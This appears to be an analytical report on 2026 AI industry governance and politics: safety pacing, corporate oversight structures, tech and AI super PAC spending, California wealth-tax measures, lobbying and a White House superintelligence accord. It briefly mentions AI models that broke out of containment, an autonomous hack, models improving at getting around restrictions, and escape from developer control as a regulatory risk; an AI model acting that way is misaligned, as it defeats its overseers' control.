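*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) replies that a leading company can change what its rivals do. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

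Some practices have spread in roughly this way. The other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a trial with four outside groups. But the White House had urged developers to do this between the two announcements, and OpenAI had already brought in outside reviewers after the July breach, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision.

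Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company pulls its rivals toward more powerful AI as well as toward better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The Next Web recounts that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public and then released it.

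Leaders can also try to give governments and safety researchers more time. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock found that even a 60-day wait for each new model, the minimum Amodei wants the law to require, would delay superintelligence by only about four months. His voluntary measures are therefore more useful as practice for a stricter common rule than as a way to gain time.

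### What structure can explain

Five companies are too few to settle much. If structure had no effect and the ranking were random, the two companies with guardians would still take the top two places one time in ten.

Founders choose their companies' structures, and this is a bigger problem for the comparison than luck. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then designed a trust to keep safety a priority. They would probably have run a fairly cautious company even with ordinary shares. Musk made xAI a public benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status the next year, but he controlled the company before and after the change. A founder who dislikes outside limits is unlikely to adopt strong ones, so a comparison of Anthropic and xAI mostly shows differences between their founders.

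The companies' circumstances also differ. Alphabet and Meta have huge advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers trusting their models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, and embarrassing breakouts that gave them problems to fix. ABC News reported that Meta also disclosed an autonomous hack.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, since its founders and line of business change less. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the limit on what investors could earn, which should have made it less cautious, but its long pauses came afterwards. Anthropic had the same kind of trust both when it dropped its promise in February 2026 and when it delayed its next model in November. Both companies' conduct changed a great deal without a matching change in control. The more obvious cause is that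 the models had become much better at hacking and getting around restrictions.

A company's structure may still influence its conduct by affecting who works there. A public mission and independent overseers may attract employees who care about safety, and those employees may push for it long before any question reaches the board. This effect would be slow and very hard to separate from the founders' own influence on hiring.

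### When guardians say no

Direct evidence would be a case in which guardians overruled managers who wanted to go ahead. Altman's dismissal in 2023 comes closest, but it lasted only five days and, according to OpenAI's own investigation, wasn't about product safety.

The 2026 pauses don't look like cases of this kind. Altman promised that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until developers agreed on common standards, and Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on a higher standard. Neither said guardians had forced the decision on him. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees may still have pressed for it privately, or the managers may have acted early because they expected the guardians to object.

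A useful case would be one where records show that managers wanted to release a model, the guardians refused, and the refusal held for months while rivals took customers. It would prove that the guardians' power can withstand financial pressure, but not that they judged the danger correctly. A single refusal might also depend heavily on the particular people involved.

A long period without any refusal is much harder to interpret. Managers may be proposing nothing the guardians would reject, or the guardians may be approving whatever they receive. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing, after a delay, what its managers asked the safety committee to approve and what changes the committee required. Anthropic's trust doesn't approve releases, so the equivalent record would show whether the directors the trust elected had ever voted against the founders on a release.

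## What technology money achieved in elections

Only public officials can make rules that bind every AI developer, and in 2026 technology founders, investors and companies spent record sums to influence which officials voters elected. Most of the candidates their super PACs backed in close general elections lost. But in California, a group of billionaires defeated a tax on their own wealth.

### How super PACs work

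An individual may give a candidate for Congress no more than $3,500 per election, as Cameron (2026) notes in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*. A super PAC, by contrast, is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government may not limit what companies and unions spend on political speech independently of candidates. The Court reasoned that such spending does not corrupt candidates because candidates don't control it. A federal appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to donations to groups that only spend independently.

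Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. The ban on coordination also has gaps. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission let super PACs plan door-to-door canvassing with campaigns. Super PACs are still at a disadvantage when buying television advertising, because stations must offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election but can charge super PACs more.

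Companies can also give to super PACs, but they have more reasons to hold back than founders, who need nobody's consent to spend their own fortunes. Executives would be spending shareholders' money, and companies have customers and employees in both parties. Federal contractors such as SpaceX may not give to super PACs in federal elections, though the ban doesn't cover their owners.

Elon Musk may also hardly notice the cost. His donations for the 2026 elections came to $486 million, according to a Bloomberg count quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). At the offer price, his SpaceX shares were worth about $700 billion, excluding those he hasn't earned, so his donations equaled about 0.07 percent of their value. For a household with $200,000, the same proportion would be $140.

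### Musk in 2024 and 2026

Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 election, according to *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of it went through his super PAC, America PAC, which sent canvassers to swing states and gave $1 million a day to registered voters who had signed its petition. Donald Trump won all seven swing states. He carried Pennsylvania by about 120,000 votes, so Musk would have decided the result there if he had persuaded a little over 60,000 people to switch sides. But Trump could have lost Pennsylvania and any one of the other six and still become president.

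The pattern of the results doesn't suggest a large effect. Compared with 2020, Trump's margin improved by about 6 points nationally but by only about 3 in Pennsylvania. This isn't a fair test either, because the Democrats also concentrated their money in the swing states. Musk may have made some difference, but nobody can say how much. (He did get a role in Trump's government afterwards.)

In April 2025 Musk's candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court lost by 10 points, after Musk and his groups had spent more than $20 million. The next month he said he would do "a lot less" political spending. He then gave far more than before. Stanciuc reports that about $212 million of that money supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988.

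Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter alone, compared with Paxton's $18 million, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). He also made use of Musk's spending in one of his own ads, where he stood in front of a wall of televisions, each playing a different attack ad that Musk had paid for.

The election forecaster Logan Phillips put Talarico's margin at 10 points. He told Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, that outside spending predicts results poorly, while donations from ordinary individuals predict them well. But small donations partly reflect a candidate's existing popularity, so their predictive power doesn't show that they win votes.

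### Separating crypto money from AI money

Super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

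That count is poor evidence about AI, because roughly $64 million of the losing money was crypto money spent on the Senate race in Ohio. Nine days later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put crypto's part of the total at $170 million. The table groups White's figures for crypto, and its rows for competitive races include a few long shots.

| Type of race | Crypto money on winners | Crypto money on losers |
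|---|---|---|
| Competitive primaries and runoffs | $31 million | $18 million |
| Competitive general elections | $14 million | $70 million |
| Favorites in safe or likely seats | $39 million | Almost none |

In competitive races, then, 63 percent of the industry's primary money backed winners, but only 16 percent of its general election money did.

In 2024 the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and took credit when he lost. When he ran for the state's other Senate seat in 2026, the industry spent about 50% more to stop him, and he won. Money can hardly have decided both races, and Trump's easy victory in Ohio may have done more than the spending to defeat Brown in 2024.

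### Who paid for the AI campaigns

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

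Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, which opposes blocking state laws unless there are adequate federal safeguards (KERA News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited any use of the money on elections. That restriction may matter less than it appears, since a group that gets $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigning. Dario Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

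Meta set up its own committees. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reported in February that Meta had put $45 million into one that opposes state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more, one for each party. White's $79 million covers only congressional races, so it leaves out spending on state races.

Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Their ads don't always mention AI. One for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

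The table shows some of the races in which AI money might have mattered, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that favors data centers: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
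| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
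| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future got the result it wanted when he lost in June, even though Public First had spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat will probably still go to an advocate of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who thought Leading the Future knew it wasn't responsible for the defeat, because it hadn't celebrated.

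After that race, both networks mostly avoided close contests. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The AI industry hardly tried to win close general elections, while the crypto industry spent heavily on them and mostly failed.

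### Propositions 40 and 42

Californians can vote directly on laws, and anyone who collects enough signatures can put one on the ballot. In 2026 a healthcare workers' union proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of anyone who had more than $1 billion and lived in the state on January 1. Most of the money from this measure, Proposition 40, would have gone to healthcare. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, and the state's nonpartisan fiscal analyst estimated "tens of billions".

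Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 percent to 47.2. Wealthy opponents had spent $378.4 million on the tax and related measures, while its supporters had raised $33.5 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million. Fortune estimated that he would owe roughly $13 billion if the tax passed. By that estimate, his donation was a good investment if it reduced his chance of having to pay by 0.8 percentage points. The benefits of the tax would have been spread across about 39 million people, at roughly $2,600 each even on the union's estimate, so no supporter had a comparable financial reason to give.

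Some founders might have had to sell shares to pay the tax, but Mark Zuckerberg had arranged with Meta to pay it without losing his stake, as ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports.

Besides opposing the tax, the billionaires put two measures of their own on the ballot to cancel it. One, Proposition 42, prohibits new state taxes on personal property, including business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Billionaires supplied $159 million for it, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The campaign's public supporters included firefighter and police unions, and its ads presented the measure as protection for pensions and retirement accounts.

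The Associated Press said on November 13 that the ban on wealth taxes was set to pass. It led by 2.6 points with about 96 percent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The union plans to try again in 2028, but it will now have to overcome the ban too. The ban also prevents legislators who wanted a better-designed tax on assets from passing one.

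Without technology money, Proposition 42 would almost certainly not have been on the ballot. It is harder to tell whether advertising decided either vote. Proposition 40 would have tied if 2.8 percent of voters had switched from no to yes, so the spending was decisive if it persuaded more than about that share of voters. For Proposition 42, the threshold was about 1.3 percent.

### Does campaign spending change votes?

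Candidates who spend more usually win, but this is weak evidence that spending wins votes, because donors prefer to give to likely winners. Steven Levitt partly addressed this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that their personal appeal stayed roughly constant while their spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000, or about $250,000 in today's money, added less than a third of a percentage point to a candidate's share of the vote.

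In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where people are similar but see different numbers of ads. An unusually large advertising advantage, one standard deviation above the average, widened a party's lead by about half a percentage point. That could decide a very close race, but it would not have prevented Paxton's defeat.

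Experiments can isolate the effect of a campaign's message by choosing at random who gets it. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomize about $2 million of its early advertising. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by around five points, but that little of this gain remained a week or so later.

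The largest review, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), covers 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party. Canvassing also gets supporters to turn out fairly reliably, though it usually raises turnout by only a few percentage points among the people it reaches.

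Research on ballot measures is thinner. Older studies found that money could defeat a measure but did little to pass one. In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser accounted for each side spending more when it expects a close vote, and found that spending both for and against a measure affected the result.

### Why California went differently

The kind of election explains much of the difference. In November nearly every voter knew which candidate was the Democrat, and an ad from a crypto company was unlikely to change their vote. A ballot measure has no party label, and California's Democrats were divided over the tax. The crypto industry got much better results from its money in primaries than in general elections, which fits this explanation.

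The year was also very good for Democrats. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, estimates that they did a little more than four points better nationally than public information had suggested. Most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent on losing candidates in close general elections supported Republicans, so the same super PACs might have looked very shrewd in a Republican year.

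Many voters dislike the AI industry. The same day, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and in Ohio, Brown had campaigned on data centers and energy costs. Hostility to AI may have contributed to some candidates' defeats, but party explains more of them. Five of the six Republicans in the table lost in November, whichever network had supported or opposed them. If anger at AI companies had driven the results, candidates backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future.

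Another possible explanation is that voters who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no, which favors whoever defends existing law. This would have helped the campaign against Proposition 40 but not the one for Proposition 42, which needed a majority of yes votes. Its backers got around this by promising a ban on new taxes, which sounds like protection for what people already have.

The billionaires in California also had allies whom voters trusted more. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax and endorsed the ban, and Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association also opposed the tax. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the result as part of Californians' long tradition of rejecting higher taxes at the ballot box. However, the same voters approved a tax on high incomes that day, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes.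 California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). They were evidently willing to tax the rich in some ways, so the arguments against this tax must have convinced some of them. The eleven-to-one spending advantage presumably helped those arguments reach people.

### Claims of success

Fairshake's spokesman said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although several of the Republicans it backed had lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

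Money spent on a safe candidate can't change who wins, but it may still earn gratitude. Money can also frighten politicians whom a super PAC never opposes. If a super PAC has $100 million and spends $10 million against each member of Congress who crosses it, it can oppose only ten, but hundreds may worry about being among them. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports the view that the AI super PACs spent so heavily on Bores's race largely to send other candidates a message. Such threats become less credible each time the target wins, so Fairshake probably lost credibility as well as the $64 million when Brown won.

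Super PACs could test whether their ads win votes by airing them in randomly chosen areas, and could publish the results, including the failures. Researchers could study the California vote by comparing similar neighborhoods on either side of the borders between the state's television markets.

Gratitude and fear would affect how legislators behave after the election. To test for gratitude, one could compare members whom the AI super PACs supported with members who had taken the same positions on AI before 2026 but received nothing. If the support had an effect, the two groups should vote differently from 2027 on. One could test for fear in the Senate, where only a third of seats come up every two years. If fear has an effect, senators who face voters in 2028 should back away from AI regulation more than similar colleagues who don't face voters until 2032.

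## How founders influence policy outside elections

Founders can try to influence officials no matter who wins an election. They can hire lobbyists, take government jobs, talk to the president directly, buy a newspaper or social network, or threaten to move their companies and tax payments elsewhere. Lobbying is far cheaper than a national election campaign, and attending a White House dinner costs almost nothing. It is hard to tell how well any of this works because officials often already agree with the founders.

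### Lobbyists

The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly do free work for legislators who already agree with them, such as gathering facts and drafting amendments, rather than try to convert opponents. A member of Congress with a small staff will then spend more time on the issues where she has help.

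Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The table's 2025 totals come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and its 2026 figures from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), both by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

| Company | 2025 | Average quarter of 2025 | April–June 2026 |
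|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.6 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $4.2 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.2 million |

Amazon spent $17.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports, and to $1.97 million in the quarter after that. (Counts for Alphabet vary, probably because it reports through several subsidiaries, as Fortune (2026) notes.)

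Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more that quarter than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

These sums are tiny for such companies. Meta spent less on lobbying in all of 2025 than on two hours of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, so lobbying can be worth the money even if it rarely succeeds. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and whether it got its way. Defenders of existing policy usually won. Lobbying should therefore be more useful for stopping a new law than for getting one passed.

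### Founders in government

Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Musk led it in practice until the end of May. He was a special government employee, a status that lets outsiders work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their businesses. Such employees may not take part in decisions that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, but the White House said Musk would identify his own conflicts of interest.

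Musk's team canceled contracts and pushed agencies to cut staff. One of them, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software and lost some of its few specialists in automated driving. Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion, but federal spending rose that year.

Musk had much less power over Congress. In June 2025 he attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill, mostly because it would add to the national debt, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Congress still passed the bill, which ended a tax credit of up to $7,500 for people who bought electric cars, including Teslas. Musk's government post had given him direct authority over agencies that his lobbyists could only have petitioned, but he depended on the president's goodwill to keep that authority.

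David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Issue One reports that he gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. Light regulation would probably make many of these investments more valuable. But presidents choose advisers whose opinions they like, so Sacks's appointment doesn't prove that he changed Trump's mind.

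Other founders have advisory posts. In 2026 Zuckerberg joined Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive Jensen Huang, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen on a White House advisory council. Issue One points out that the announcement came hours after juries in California and New Mexico had ruled against Meta in cases about harm to children.

### Talking to the president

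A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so official figures largely miss his own meetings and phone calls. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether campaign donations help people get meetings with officials. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns, and told a random selection of the offices about the donations. Senior officials in the offices that were told were three to four times as likely to make themselves available.

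Huang's meetings with Trump came before decisions worth billions of dollars to Nvidia. The administration blocked sales of the company's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Huang met Trump that July, and within days Nvidia announced that it could resume sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. These decisions went against the position of at least one large AI developer, Anthropic, which had argued for tighter controls on chips. But Sacks also favored selling chips to China, to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so Huang may have had less persuading to do than the timing suggests.

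Access to the White House can also protect a founder from questioning by Congress. According to Issue One, the White House intervened so that Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not have to testify about child safety at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026.

### Owning the media

Musk owns X, formerly Twitter, so he can campaign against a bill there without an editor's approval. In December 2024 he posted more than 100 times in one day against a bipartisan bill to fund the government, and House leaders dropped it. Trump also came out against the bill that day, so its failure can't be attributed to Musk alone.

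In 2023, Germain Gauthier and three colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to see posts in chronological order or in an order chosen by X's algorithm (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held more conservative views on some subjects, such as the criminal investigations of Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the conservative activists it had shown them.

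That experiment measured the algorithm's effects, not the owner's influence over it. Before Musk bought Twitter, the company's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries they examined. But an owner can decide whether to correct such an imbalance, and doesn't have to disclose the decision.

Jeff Bezos, who bought The Washington Post in 2013, has influenced it more openly. In October 2024 he stopped its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, arguing that endorsements make a newspaper look biased. About 250,000 readers canceled their subscriptions. In February 2025 he told the opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets. Google's founders had cited the Post's ownership as a model of how concentrated control can protect serious reporting, but whether it does depends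 on who has control.

### Threatening to leave

States compete for companies and rich taxpayers. Companies' moves to Texas and Nevada helped persuade Delaware to change its company law. Zuckerberg told Meta's directors in 2026 that he might leave California, where voters were about to consider a tax on billionaires.

Threats to move away because of a tax are believable when moving is easy and the tax is large. *Taxing Billionaires* (2023), by Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, found that after a 2001 federal change suddenly made it more expensive for the very rich to die in states with an estate tax, the number of the 400 richest Americans living in those states fell by 35 percent compared with other states. Most states would still have gained revenue from an estate tax, because each estate that remained paid so much.

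Founders gain less by moving to escape rules about their products. OpenAI warned in 2024 that a proposed California safety law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But a company that moved to Texas would still have to follow California's rules to do business in California, and few AI developers can afford to give up that market.

### Does policy follow the rich?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure unequal influence. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the affluent, meaning people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful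 interest groups.

Gilens and Page then estimated how each group's preferences related to policy outcomes, holding the other groups' preferences constant. Affluent people and interest groups appeared to have a lot of influence, and average citizens almost none. When one in five affluent people supported a change, the government adopted it about 18 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when four in five did. The estimated influence of business groups was nearly twice that of mass-membership groups.

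The views of average and affluent Americans were closely related, so their effects are hard to separate. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the method could seriously underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also noted that the preferences of all three groups together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

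In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on about 90 percent of the policy questions studied. They disagreed on 185, and the rich got their way on 53 percent of those. If coin tosses had decided those 185 outcomes, the split would be at least that uneven nearly half the time.

Gilens replied that Bashir's simulations rested on mistaken assumptions. He and Page also objected to counting how often affluent and average citizens each win, because this treats slight disagreements the same as large ones. They maintained that policy follows the affluent when the gap is wide, and that average citizens have no real power if they get what they want only because richer people want it too.

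The critics' best evidence is the near-even split between affluent people and average citizens, which makes it hard to believe that affluent people reliably beat everyone else. It doesn't show that average citizens have much influence, because the same split could arise if neither group had any and interest groups or inertia decided the outcome.

Neither side measured the influence of founders. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, and the data end before most of today's technology fortunes existed. Founders' policy preferences may also differ from those of other rich people. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Like Democrats, most favored higher taxes on the rich and government programs for the poor,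 but they were closer to Republicans in opposing regulation, especially of employment.

The three researchers think these views come from temperament as well as self-interest. In a separate survey of undergraduates, computer science majors already differed from biology majors in some of the same ways. If the researchers are right, more political power for technology entrepreneurs could mean more redistribution but weaker regulation. Most of their respondents were not billionaires, however, and in 2026 several of the richest founders funded efforts to defeat a tax on their own wealth.

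### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Minkin, writing for Issue One, reported that large technology companies strongly backed the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it and asked for a federal transparency standard. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Its supporters tried to attach a similar measure to a defense bill later that year and failed again. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition.

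In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look for federal funding they could withhold from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal state laws, though Issue One calls the order a moratorium on AI regulation. The order gave companies that wanted a ban the support of federal lawyers, but judges could still uphold the state laws.

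In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most capable models to take precautions against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue those that didn't. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Anthropic thought an amended version would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI wanted companies that followed federal or European rules to count as complying.

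Much the same happened in New York. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. According to Michigan Public, the act requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

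States adopted these laws despite opposition from some companies, but those companies mostly got their way on what the laws contain. The developers also disagreed less than their campaign donations suggest. Tech Oversight, a campaign group, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. By October 2026, Anthropic was asking for something similar.

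*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws, including SB 53. Under the draft, registered outside evaluators would assess the most capable models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. AI safety advocates complained that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, was stronger. Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

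Anthropic's earlier position was that Congress shouldn't block state laws without adequate federal safeguards, so the draft doesn't necessarily contradict it. But a company that asks for regulation can still try to keep the rules narrow.

### Zuckerberg's draft

Zuckerberg's part in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is unusually well documented. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at the dinner. He discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text.

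The companies promised four layers of control over their most capable models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls on what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

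The original text had no penalties or deadlines. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, though Microsoft's chief executive and Bezos attended the lunch.

The accord's signatories wanted different things from it. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as a sufficient answer to safety concerns (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also used the word "start", but his draft suited companies that preferred to police themselves. Those companies got their way, at least for now, because the accord created no legal duties.

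The government has since made the promises more specific. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force met the six companies in early December. The companies agreed to set up the internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards. The accord gives nobody the power to fine a company that misses a date.

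Zuckerberg clearly influenced the text but may not have changed the policy. Trump had resisted calls for new AI rules before the dinner. Without Zuckerberg's draft, he might have signed a different pledge or none at all.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The companies did not get everything they wanted from the administration. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Lau and colleagues report that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the AI task force that deals with the same companies over the accord.

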